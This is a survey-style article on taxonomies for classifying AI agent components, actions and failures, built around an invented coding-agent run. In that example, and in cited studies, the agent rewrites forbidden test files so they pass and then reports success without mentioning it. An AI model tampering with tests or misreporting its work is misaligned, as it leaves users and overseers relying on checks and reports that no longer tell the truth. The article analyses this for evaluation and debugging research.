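# Taxonomies of AI agent behaviour: classifying components, actions and failures

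## Agents, traces and what a taxonomy is for

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and reading the results. Every run leaves a record of what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. A taxonomy of agent behaviour is a set of defined categories for sorting the contents of such records, or the systems that produced them. The categories can cover an agent's parts, what it does during a run and how it fails. Researchers have proposed many of these taxonomies, which differ a good deal, partly because they were designed for different purposes.

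### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It retains nothing from one call to the next and cannot open a file. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore counts it as an agent only once surrounding software supplies memory, tools and a loop. In the loop, the software sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result to the model and starts again.

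That software is the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. Claude Code, for instance, is a harness, and Claude is its model. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) sets a stricter test. The software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, and give the model tools to perceive and change its surroundings. It must decide what enters and leaves the model's context, the text the model can see at one time. It must also include at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions, such as a hard limit or a check performed by ordinary code. A loop with tools but no such control is a harness under the broad definition, but Macedo would call it a demo because it relies on the model to do as instructed.

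In testing, "harness" can also mean an evaluation harness, the software that gives an agent its tasks, records its steps and grades the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a model and its agent harness together. A bad score may therefore have little to do with the model. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, then 95% after researchers fixed faults in the tasks and the grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

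Some systems divide a job among several agents that have separate roles and exchange messages. A planner might hand work to a programmer, and a tester might then check it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied such systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and found failures that a single agent cannot have. In one run, an agent had the username format that a service required but did not send it to the supervising agent, which did not request it and kept failing to log in.

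### What a trace holds and a pass rate leaves out

The record of one run is called a trace, a trajectory or a transcript. Anthropic's guide uses all three terms for the complete record of one attempt at a task, including its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgements about agent runs, divides the record into spans, each a single call to the model or to a tool together with its result. The model's reasoning is not always available to read, because access to it depends on the model and the set-up (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, 2026).

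Traces are long. The ones Cemri and colleagues read for their multi-agent study averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Most agent benchmarks avoid the need to read traces by marking each run as a pass or a fail based on its final result, then reporting the share that passed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe what is lost when a run is recorded only as a pass or a fail. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project. Passing runs can also differ, since an agent that fixed a bug may have understood it or copied the patch from the project's version history.

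They also tested the point on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents act as customer-service staff for a simulated airline. They read the logs of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine tasks had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeded five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, so much of the agents' apparent weakness came from faults in the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the policy when a customer persisted.

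Anthropic's guide advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that an agent that succeeds by a shortcut may fail when its surroundings change slightly. The two positions are more compatible than they seem. An evaluator can grade the product and still read the path to find out what the grade means, as Anthropic's guide also recommends.

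### An example run

In this invented run, a user gives a coding agent the task "make the date parser accept two-digit years; do not change the test files". A date parser is code that turns text such as "3/4/26" into a date, and the test files hold small programs that check whether the code works.

1. The agent plans to find the parser, edit it and run the tests.
2. It reads an outdated note in its memory that names the wrong module (a file of code).
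3. It edits that module.
4. It calls the test tool with a path that does not exist and gets an error.
5. It repeats the call unchanged.
6. It corrects the path, and two tests fail.
7. It rewrites the two tests so that they pass.
8. It reports success without mentioning the tests.

A grader that runs the current tests would pass this run, but one that kept a copy of the original tests would fail it. In either case, the user could not learn from the verdict about the outdated note, the repeated call or the omission in the report.

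Most of these steps have counterparts in real traces. Cemri and colleagues report a 15.7% prevalence of repeated steps in 1,642 multi-agent traces. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls step 7 "test-oracle tampering", a term that covers changes to tests, expected outputs or anything else that decides whether code is correct. For step 8, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions. The study counted misalignment episodes, roughly the occasions when an agent acted against what its user wanted, and inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of those episodes, not of all sessions.

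It is less certain how often agents do what this one does at step 7. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps. The agents edited test files in 445 of them, as expected, since the task asked for new tests. They also removed 101 lines that stated what a test should find, but an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed. The run in the example is therefore possible, but perhaps unusually unlucky.

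### Taxonomy, dimension, category, code

The most exact definition of a taxonomy comes from research on information systems. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy T as a set of dimensions, each of which is a set of at least two characteristics:

T = {D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ}, where Dᵢ = {Cᵢ₁, Cᵢ₂, …}

A dimension is a question that the classifier asks of every case. Its characteristics, or categories, are the possible answers. Every case must receive exactly one answer to each question, so the categories of a dimension must not overlap and must together cover every case.

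For the steps of the example run, one dimension might be "what was the agent working on?", with the answers *its plan*, *its memory*, *source code*, *the test tool*, *a test file* and *the message to the user*. Another might be "did the step break an explicit instruction?", answered *yes* or *no*. Step 5 would be classified as *the test tool* and *no*, and step 7 as *a test file* and *yes*.

Lists of failure modes, the recurring ways in which runs go wrong, don't fit this rule well because one run can go wrong in several ways. One formal solution is to treat each failure mode as a separate dimension, marked *present* or *absent*. A list of 14 modes then becomes 14 yes-or-no questions, with 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible combinations of answers. The other solution is to classify single steps instead of whole runs. This helps, but a single step can still do two things at once, as step 7 does when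 it breaks an instruction and conceals a test result.

In qualitative research, a code is a short label that a reader attaches to a passage of text. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, write each code as a verb and a noun and call the full set a codebook. For failures, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, give every code a name, a description and an evidence pattern, meaning the signs in a trace that justify using the code. A code for step 5 might have the name "repeats failed call", the description "issues a tool call that has just returned an error, with nothing changed", and the evidence pattern "two consecutive identical calls with an error message between them". These details let two people label the same trace separately and compare results.

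Many published taxonomies offer less. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed a taxonomy and found that some of the taxonomies were plain lists. In 30 of the papers, they could not identify how the authors arrived at their categories.

### Checklists, critiques and tags

Three other tools serve similar purposes. One is the checklist, which Scriven (2000) defines in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists* as a list of things to consider separately in order to perform a task. Checklists commonly serve as memory aids. A reviewer of the example run might check whether the tests ran, whether the test files are unchanged and whether the report mentions every edit. These questions help the reviewer inspect the run carefully, but they do not classify it. Some checklists do support classification, such as the diagnostic ones Scriven describes for mechanics and toxicologists. *AgentRx*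 (2026) applies this idea to agents, using questions compiled by hand from a failure taxonomy. One question is whether the agent attempted a tool call with concrete arguments at the failing step.

A free-text critique explains in ordinary prose what went wrong, for example that the agent trusted an old note, edited the wrong file and then changed the tests. Cemri and colleagues, in the paper on adaptive taxonomies, contrast critiques with scores, which last and can be compared between runs but don't explain why a run failed. A critique does explain this, but each run needs a new one in different words, so it is hard to count how often the same problem recurs. Named codes are supposed to supply both the reason and the count, but they leave out detail. The code "relied on outdated memory" doesn't identify which note was wrong, and the person who has to correct the note needs to know. Critiques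 and codes are often used together in practice. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a language model first describes each trace in free text along six dimensions, then merges the descriptions into at most eight categories per dimension.

Tags are labels that anyone may attach without agreed definitions. Golder and Huberman, in *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, studied them on Delicious, a website where people saved and labelled bookmarks. Tags have an advantage over folders because an article about African cats can carry both "africa" and "cats", while a folder system forces one to come before the other. But people use different words for the same thing, use the same word for different things, and choose broader or narrower words depending on what they know. In the example run, this would make tag counts misleading. One reader might tag step 5 "loop", another "tool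 error", and a third "retry", which fits the sensible correction at step 6 just as well.

### Four uses that pull in different directions

Nickerson and colleagues recommend that the designer of a taxonomy start with its users and purpose. In their example, computer platforms are classified one way for buyers who care about processing power and another way for buyers who care about how they will use the machine. They aim for a useful taxonomy and think that a best or correct one cannot be defined. Taxonomies of agents have four competing purposes.

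Some researchers want to describe what agents do, whether or not anything goes wrong. Gao and colleagues' codebook covers ordinary actions such as planning, retrieving and evaluating. All eight steps of the example run would therefore get labels, and the edit at step 3 would be labelled much like any other edit.

Categories used for debugging should point to a repair. Cemri and colleagues sort failures by whether a developer would intervene in the harness, one agent's assigned role, or the task knowledge that the agents lack. In the example run, a developer could trace the failure back to step 2 and make old notes expire. The categories can be specific to one system and need not be complete. A guide in OpenAI's developer cookbook aims to reduce thousands of agent events to a few understandable patterns, rather than build a perfect taxonomy, and then examine one pattern to find where a person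 should look next.

A category such as "edits the module named in the old note" might be exactly what one team needs, but it would be useless for comparing ten agents. Comparison requires labels that mean the same thing for every system. *OpenClawBench* (2026) therefore uses a closed set of five kinds of process fault, records them separately from whether the task succeeded, and sends doubtful cases to review.

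People who manage risk start with the harm. *AgentDoG* (2026) labels each unsafe run by the source of the risk, the failure mode and the real-world harm. From this perspective, the repeated call at step 5 hardly matters, but steps 7 and 8 do, because they leave a user relying on tests that no longer check what they used to.

How sure a classifier has to be also depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues argue that someone searching for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, should worry most about missing a case, because a person can check the few alarms by hand. Someone who wants to know whether a behaviour lowers the success rate has to limit both misses and false alarms. Two projects could therefore use the same definition of a category but need different rules for applying it.

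Several steps in the example run could be classified as the failure. The outdated note came first and led the agent to the wrong module, but the agent could have looked at that module and noticed that it was not the parser. At step 6 the agent could still have recovered by resuming the search, or by stopping and telling the user that two tests failed. Instead it rewrote the tests, which broke the one prohibition in the task, and then sent a report that gave the user no reason to check. The report might deserve its own label even if the parser had worked, since a report can misdescribe work that succeeded, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Software engineers call the links in such a chain fault, error and failure, but these terms do not determine which link a taxonomy should record. The developer might choose step 2 and the user step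 7 or step 8, and it is unclear whether they would be disagreeing about one failure or identifying different ones.

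## Criteria for a good classification

The purpose of the taxonomy determines whether the example run belongs under its outdated note or its rewritten tests. Once the designer has settled the purpose, Nickerson and colleagues ask for a meta-characteristic, the general property from which every category must follow. A team repairing its agent might choose "what a developer would have to change". This would allow the category "relied on an outdated note", since the developer can make notes expire, but exclude "delayed the user by an afternoon", which a risk manager might want. The rule is meant to stop designers from collecting every property they can observe and hoping for a pattern. Nickerson and colleagues admit that in their own work the meta-characteristic sometimes became clear only partway through.

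### Working in rounds

Once the purpose is fixed, the designer works in rounds. A round can start from cases, in which case the designer gathers some, notes the properties that distinguish them and groups those properties into dimensions. It can also start from theory, with the designer proposing dimensions and then looking for cases to fill each category. Nickerson and colleagues recommend starting from cases when the designer has plenty of data but little understanding of the subject, and from theory when the reverse is true. The designer can switch approaches in later rounds. To demonstrate the method, they classified mobile applications by how people interact with them. Voice calls, messaging and mobile television gave them two dimensions: whether the interaction happens in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. They then gathered five more applications.

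A designer who starts from theory might propose planning, editing, testing and reporting as the stages of a coding task. Seven steps in the example run fit these stages, but the agent reads a note in step 2, which doesn't fit any of them, so the designer needs another round of revision.

The rounds end when the taxonomy meets conditions that the designer chose at the start. Some are objective, such as that every category contains at least one case and that the last round did not add, merge or split any category. Others require judgement, and Nickerson and colleagues give five. A taxonomy should be concise, with few enough dimensions for people to keep in mind (they suggest a limit of seven, plus or minus two). It should be robust enough to separate the cases its users care about. It should be comprehensive, with a place for every known case, and extendible, so that a designer can add categories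 when new kinds of case appear. It should also be explanatory, so that people can learn something about a run from its category without rereading the trace.

Conciseness and robustness can conflict, since telling more cases apart usually takes more categories. *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes* (Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen, 2023) found that they don't always conflict. It measured robustness by checking whether the categories in a group are closer in meaning to one another than to categories elsewhere. Omniclass, a classification for the North American construction industry, scored 0.79, and its British counterpart Uniclass scored 0.63. The two tied on conciseness, even though Omniclass has about 2,000 more bottom-level categories. If the measure is fair, the choice of categories matters as well as their number.

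Nickerson and colleagues regard their five qualities as necessary but not sufficient. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular. Their method is still used for agent taxonomies. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) follows it and uses their usefulness criteria as its subjective stopping conditions.

### Categories that follow from the repair

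An older scheme from software engineering starts from what a team can do about a defect. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) describe how programmers at IBM sorted defects into eight types by what they had changed to fix them. Fixing an *assignment* defect takes a few lines of code, for example to set a variable's starting value, while fixing a *function* defect requires a formal change to the design. The other types are interface, checking, timing, algorithm, documentation and build, which covers mistakes in managing versions and libraries. Each type points to a stage of development. Function defects, for example, point to high-level design even when they surface in the final tests.

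Chillarege and colleagues avoided asking programmers where a defect came from. They regard the answer as an opinion because the programmer has to guess, whereas anyone who has just fixed a defect knows what the fix changed.

They also set conditions on the categories as a whole. The categories must be relatable to the process that produced the defects, and together they must span it, so that every part the team wants to draw conclusions about shows up in the data. This is stricter than having a place for every case. A scheme with the categories "code" and "other" has a place for every fault in the example run, but if outdated notes began to ruin hundreds of runs, the team would see only a rise in "other".

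The scheme is somewhat difficult to apply to agents. If a developer responds to the example run by making notes expire, the label "memory" describes an actual repair. An annotator who only reads the trace has to imagine the repair, and step 7 could be repaired in several ways: with a clearer prompt, a better model, or a permission that stops the agent from writing to test files. Choosing one is close to the guesswork that Chillarege and colleagues wanted to avoid.

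Freimut, Denger and Ketterer (2005), in *An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification*, ran into the same difficulty when they built a scheme for classifying defects in engine-control software at Bosch. They asked developers where each defect originated and at first offered three answers: the concept, the function specification and the code. They dropped the first answer after interviews showed that concept defects were hard to identify.

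### Run, episode or step

A classification also has to define what counts as one case. If a case is a whole run, the example run can get only one label, although it contains four failure modes: "relied on outdated memory", "repeated a failed call", "tampered with tests" and "misreported the work".

For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected agent failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, report problems and propose changes. Of the 467 reports and proposed changes that described a failure, 301 described more than one.

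Marking each failure mode as present or absent keeps all four, but it loses their order and connections. The list doesn't show that the outdated note led to the wrong edit or that the repeated call was harmless. The counts also become harder to interpret, because one bad run adds to four totals. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) addresses this for banks and other financial firms that keep risk registers. An incident may have several causes, but the firm must file it under one primary event so that it does not count the same loss twice.

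Labelling single steps instead can hide a failure that spans two of them. "Repeated a failed call" describes a relation between steps 4 and 5, so an annotator who looked only at step 5 would see an ordinary call to the test tool. Step counts also depend on the harness, because a harness that records a call and its result separately produces more steps than one that records them together.

Li and colleagues use an intermediate unit, the failure episode, which is one occurrence of one fault together with its symptom and context. Steps 2 and 3 of the example run would form one episode, and steps 4 and 5 would form another. To separate episodes, they had a language model split each GitHub record into single faults before anyone assigned labels, and then inspected the results by hand. The model had no access to the taxonomy, so the categories could not influence what it treated as a separate failure.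 The 467 records yielded 1,196 episodes. One badly built system can produce dozens of similar episodes, so episodes from the same source are not independent evidence, and Li and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for this.

For the example run, the episode seems the best of these units. It groups the repeated calls and separates them from the tampering. It leaves unclear whether steps 7 and 8 are one failure or two, because the agent may have left the tests out of its report to hide what it had done or written a careless summary.

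### Several questions instead of one list

Even a single episode has several aspects. The agent's reliance on the outdated note happened at a certain stage, involved a certain capability and was somebody's or something's responsibility. A taxonomy can treat each of these as a separate dimension. Take four stages (understanding, planning, execution and reporting), five capabilities (memory, reasoning, tool use, self-monitoring and communication) and three sources of responsibility (the agent, its surroundings, or both). The example run might then look like this:

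| Episode | Stage | Capability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an outdated note (steps 2–3) | execution | memory | both |
| Repeats a failed call (steps 4–5) | execution | self-monitoring | agent |
| Rewrites the tests (step 7) | execution | reasoning | agent |
| Leaves the rewrite out of its report (step 8) | reporting | communication | agent |

The designer defines only 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 terms, but they yield 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. A flat list with the same detail would need 60 definitions, and an annotator would have to choose among all of them at once. Adding a fifth stage would require one new definition and create 15 new combinations. Freimut and colleagues recommend between five and nine values for a dimension, arguing that people cannot hold many more in short-term memory.

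The saving is real only if the dimensions vary independently. Li and colleagues combine five stages with six capabilities to make 30 cells, and describe the two axes as intentionally orthogonal. But 827 of their 1,586 fully labelled records (52.1%) fall in one cell, taking actions during execution. Across the whole dataset, 65.7% of records fall in the execution stage and 53.5% under the capability of taking actions, so if the two were unrelated, their shared cell would hold about 35%. Of the 852 records labelled as failures in taking actions, 97% belong to the execution stage, so labelling the stage adds very little information about those records.

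Part of the trouble is that "orthogonal" has two meanings. Li and colleagues mean that any capability can in principle fail at any stage, even if some combinations are rare. Freimut and colleagues use the word to mean that only one category within a dimension fits each defect. The concentration of failures may also reflect what programmers report on GitHub, since a broken tool call is easier to notice than a poor plan. The stage dimension could still be worth keeping for reasoning failures, which can occur while the agent interprets the task, plans or writes its answer.

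A frequent mistake is to put answers to different questions into one list. The list "memory errors, tool errors, late errors and serious errors" mixes which part failed, when it failed and how serious the failure was. The error at step 7 is both late and serious, and better definitions would not remove this overlap, because the two categories are not alternatives. Politano finds the same fault in many registers of AI risk. These registers list prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, as a separate risk, although it is a cause of events such as an unauthorised payment. Politano recommends recording cause, event and impact separately.

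### Testing for overlap and gaps

Categories that look distinct can still overlap when applied to data. Chellingi, G and Bagal (2026), in *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies*, had a coding agent build four taxonomies of customer feedback from collections of 1,940 and 5,000 records. A language model then checked the category names, each category's parent and the pairs of neighbouring categories, and every taxonomy passed. But between a third and three-quarters of the records in each generated taxonomy fell under more than one top-level branch, compared with about a fifth in the two companies' existing taxonomies. One generated taxonomy also had a level at which all 158 categories had exactly one subcategory, so those subcategories added no distinctions.

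Freimut and colleagues looked for overlaps before collecting data. They took the categories in pairs and asked developers to think of a defect that would fit both. If a developer found one, the researchers clarified the definitions or merged the categories. "Repeats a failed call" and "ignores an error message" would fail this test because step 5 fits both.

Gaps are harder to judge, because a designer can make any list exhaustive by adding "other". The number of cases placed in that category is more informative. Li and colleagues allow general labels only where the evidence supports nothing more specific. One of these labels, for failures outside the agent's control, covered 6.4% of their GitHub episodes.

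### Boundary rules and remedies

Definitions usually leave some cases between two categories, so annotators need a written rule for them. Li and colleagues assign each episode to the stage where the evidence shows the defect entered or, if the evidence doesn't show this, to the stage where it first became visible. They treat a malformed command as a failure in taking actions and a repeated failed retry as a failure of self-regulation. Under these rules, step 4 of the example run goes in the first category and step 5 in the second. The rule about stages is less helpful for step 7. An annotator could trace the rewritten tests back to the outdated note, but the agent also made a new choice when it saw the tests fail. The codebook would need another rule for when a new choice starts a new episode.

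Politano separates two similar kinds of event by whether an outsider manipulated the agent. The event is unauthorised execution if an outsider did, and an autonomous policy violation if the agent overstepped its limits unprompted. Step 7 is clearly an autonomous policy violation.

Designers often leave guidelines for using and updating a taxonomy until last. Usman and colleagues proposed a widely cited 13-step method for software engineering taxonomies, which begins with the field, the objective and the subject matter and puts these guidelines at step 12. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) works through the steps. *What should I document?* (2019) applies the method to programming documentation but leaves the guidelines to future work.

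Boundaries are easier to place when each category leads to a different remedy. Li and colleagues split failures that look alike if they differ in cause, diagnostic signal or repair, and keep a category only if it has diagnostic or engineering value. They give the example of a tool call that might fail because the agent invented an argument, because the outside service was down, or because the service returned garbled data that the agent did not check. These failures look much the same to the user, but the first is repaired in the agent, the second in the monitoring of the service, and the third at the connection between them. In the example run, a limit on identical retries would deal with step 5 but not with step 7, which is a good reason to put them in separate categories.

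### Useful without being natural

One could object that all these criteria only refine an arbitrary choice, because agent runs have no built-in division into memory failures and reasoning failures, and someone with other interests would divide them differently. Nickerson and colleagues largely accept this. They describe taxonomies as having no truth value, and expect designers who choose different stopping conditions to get somewhat different results.

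Even a taxonomy that cannot be true or false can fail to serve its purpose. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen suggest giving people a case and measuring how quickly and accurately they place it, then giving them a category and checking what they can correctly infer about its members. Chellingi and colleagues tested their taxonomies against one stated purpose, dividing customer feedback among product teams. Two taxonomies from the same coding agent scored similarly on the usual checks, but they differed by 27 percentage points in how much feedback crossed branches, and one was worse than a random division at keeping related issues together. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), evaluators likewise receive the intended use along with the taxonomy, and a separate test measures whether annotators apply the categories consistently.

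Such tests are uncommon. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen reviewed 270 software engineering papers that proposed taxonomies and found that only 56 considered any quality attribute. The objection is therefore partly justified for the taxonomies researchers usually publish, since an untested division might well be arbitrary.

### Whether defect classification repaid its cost

The longest experience with schemes of this kind comes from classifying software defects. At IBM, classifying a defect took from under a minute to four minutes, according to Chillarege and colleagues. At four minutes each, a thousand defects would take about 67 hours. Teams also had to change their tools and procedures and attend classes of about three hours.

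The benefits of classification are harder to measure in hours. In one pilot, Chillarege and colleagues classified the defects of a component whose development had gone badly. By the last period, function defects made up almost half the total, a sign that the team should have reviewed the design again instead of testing more. The researchers already knew how the project had turned out, so this is weak evidence that the team would have acted in time. A study of defects that corrupted memory in an IBM operating system is more persuasive. The leading trigger was boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of the permitted range. Timing, which engineers commonly believed was the main trigger, accounted for only 12.4% of cases. Inspecting code for boundary conditions was therefore likely to find more of these defects than testing on many kinds of hardware, for the same money or less.

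At Bosch, the classification revealed three types of specification defect that reviews often missed, and the company changed its review process. Freimut and colleagues do not report what the scheme cost, whether reviews missed fewer defects afterwards, or how a comparable team fared without it. The IBM results come from the scheme's inventors and also lack a comparison group. Both cases show that classification can change what engineers decide to do, but neither shows that the benefits exceeded the cost.

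Careless labels can also do harm. Saraiya, Lohner and Baik, in *Monitoring and Improving the Quality of ODC Data*, a case study involving Motorola, name poor data that leads to wrong analysis as an obstacle to using IBM's scheme in a large organisation. Labelling probably takes longer for agents. IBM's figure of four minutes applies to a programmer who has just fixed the defect, while an annotator with a trace of 15,000 lines has to find the failure first.

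## Components: architecture, planning, memory and tools

Researchers have written many lists of an agent's parts, which can help an annotator decide where to look first for a failure. Early lists use terms from theories of the human mind, while recent ones describe software that a developer can inspect. The lists differ most on planning, which is a part in some and something the whole system does in others.

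### An architecture borrowed from cognitive science

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) based the scheme in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* on older programs that imitate human problem solving. One of these, Soar, stores rules that pair a condition with an action, checks the conditions against its current situation and applies the rule that matches best. Because a language model turns one piece of text into another, Sumers and colleagues treat it as a very large set of such rules with probabilities attached. They argue that it therefore needs much the same components around it as Soar's rules do: several memories, a defined set of actions and a procedure for choosing among them.

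The CoALA framework divides an agent's memory into four types. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current decision, such as its goal and the last tool result. Episodic memory holds records of past events, and semantic memory holds facts about the world and the agent itself. Procedural memory holds know-how, partly in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and partly in the agent's code. In the example run, the error message at step 4 enters working memory. The note about the module belongs in semantic memory, a log of last week's run would be episodic, and the code that calls the test tool is procedural.

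Actions are external or internal. External actions, which Sumers and colleagues call grounding, let the agent interact with a robot's surroundings, a person in conversation, or software such as a website. Internal actions work on the agent's memories. Retrieval copies information from a long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to produce new information from what working memory holds, and learning writes to a long-term memory.

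A decision cycle connects these components. The agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, and the result goes into working memory for the next cycle. Many agents skip some of these steps. ReAct, an early design that alternates a written thought with an action, proposes a single action and executes it without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts, which solves puzzles, has the model propose and rate several partial solutions, then searches among them.

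These terms let a reviewer ask which memories an agent can change. SayCan, a kitchen robot, chooses from 551 fixed skills and does not write to long-term memory. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, writes new skills as code and saves them in a library. Sumers and colleagues consider changing procedural memory much riskier than storing new facts or episodes, because an agent that writes its own code can introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions.

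The boundary between an agent and its environment is harder to find in software than in a robot. Sumers and colleagues suggest using control to decide whether a Wikipedia database is part of an agent's memory or part of its environment. The live site is environment because other people can change it, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to is memory. By this test, step 2 of the example run is retrieval from semantic memory if only the agent can write to its notes file, but an external action if developers can also edit it. The trace could look identical in both cases, so an annotator would have to check who can write to the file.

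### From modules to harnesses

Surveys published around the same time used simpler lists. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent into four modules. The profile gives the agent its role, usually through a few sentences in the prompt. Memory stores what the agent has perceived, planning breaks the task into steps, and action turns decisions into results. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) lists only planning, memory and tool use. *From Language to Action* (2025) still describes the four-module list as widely adopted, and adds that actions change memory and memory shapes later plans.

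Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, objects that such lists are too coarse to distinguish real systems. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that all 13 qualify as tool-using, memory-augmented and planning. Yet one agent might retry until the tests pass, while another, Moatless Tools, explores a tree of possible repairs and scores its branches from −100 to +100. Rombaut began with six dimensions, mostly of the kind found in earlier surveys, and ended with twelve because the code varied in ways the first six did not capture.

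One of the additions covers what drives the loop. In Aider, the user chooses the files and the model only proposes edits. In nine of the 13 agents, the model chooses its own tools and decides where to look. If the example run had happened in Aider, the edit to the wrong module at step 3 would have been the user's mistake. Rombaut makes this point about such errors in general. In the four-module list, the error would fall under "action" either way.

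Rombaut's dimensions don't sort agents into exclusive types. Eleven of the 13 agents combine several kinds of loop, such as a fixed sequence of phases with a ReAct loop inside each. The dimensions are therefore better suited to describing a design than to counting the agents in each class.

The recent schemes mostly classify the harness. *Harness Engineering* finds seven subsystems in its eleven coding agents:

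- the agent loop, which also handles stopping and recovery from failure
- the connection to the model, including the assembly of prompts
- tools and actions
- memory and context
- safety and permissions
- orchestration, which starts and coordinates further agents
- extensibility, which lets users add capabilities

Some of these components can be minimal. Mini-SWE-agent covers them in about 100 lines of code, with one tool, two limits and no orchestration. Its results on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the systems compared use different models.

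Planning is missing from this list and from a six-part scheme by Meng and others, which *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) summarises as H = (E, T, C, S, L, V): execution loop, tool registry, context manager, state store, lifecycle hooks (points where other code can step in) and evaluation interface. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that training has moved reasoning and tool use largely into the model, while some other abilities still depend on external software. This probably explains why planning is missing. A developer who wants to repair the plan at step 1 may therefore find only a prompt and a model, with no separate planning module.

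Newer lists also differ on which components are central. *Harness Engineering* makes permissions a separate subsystem. *Beyond the Model* (2026) names five core modules and places permissions and logging among the supporting components, on the grounds that these are more often engineering matters or outside constraints. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts prompts as parts of the harness, which brings back something close to the old profile module. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a history instead of another set of layers. It traces how the main engineering difficulty moved from writing prompts to organising context and workflows, and then to designing the runtime, the software that keeps the agent running.

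*Elements of agentic systems*, a risk assessment reference from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, has three levels: components, design and capabilities. The components of a single agent are its model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how agents fit together, what each one may access and what the system logs. Capabilities are what the assembled system can do. The framework classes planning as a capability, along with tool use, which includes choosing the right tool.

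This separation is useful because an agent that has no test tool, one that isn't allowed to use its test tool and one that uses it badly need different fixes. GovTech's capabilities overlap a good deal, though. An agent that runs a test by typing a command is both using a tool and executing code, which GovTech lists as separate capabilities.

Steps 1 to 5 of the example run would fall into four of these schemes as follows:

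| Step | CoALA | Four modules | Seven harness subsystems | Components, design and capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans the work | reasoning, in the planning stage | planning | none; the model writes the plan | capability: planning |
| 2. Reads the outdated note | retrieval from semantic memory | memory | memory and context | component: memory |
| 3. Edits the wrong module | external action | action | tools and actions | capability: file management |
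| 4. Calls the test tool with a bad path | external action | action | tools and actions | capability: tool use |
| 5. Repeats the call | external action, chosen in a new cycle | action, or planning that ignores feedback | tools and actions, or the agent loop | capability: tool use, or planning |

The schemes classify the agent's actions at steps 2 to 4 in fairly similar ways. They differ on step 5, where the agent did not change course after the error. *Harness Engineering* assigns recovery from failure to the loop, while GovTech includes adjusting to obstacles under planning. The first view suggests adding code that blocks identical retries, and the second suggests using a model that plans better.

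### Planning

*Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts planning methods into five classes: breaking a task down, choosing among several plans, handing the work to an external planner, revising after reflection, and drawing on memory. It notes that agents often combine these methods. The classes therefore work as five separate yes-or-no questions, not as a single dimension in the sense used by Nickerson and colleagues.

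An agent can decompose a task into sub-goals all at once or as it works. If it does so all at once, it lists the sub-goals and then works through them, as at step 1 of the example run: find the parser, edit it, run the tests. Huang and colleagues think this keeps the sub-goals close to the original task, but a single mistaken step can make the plan fail unless the agent can adjust it. If the agent decomposes the task as it works, it decides on one or two sub-goals at a time and uses each result to choose the next. This tolerates errors better, though in a long run the agent may drift away from what the user wanted.

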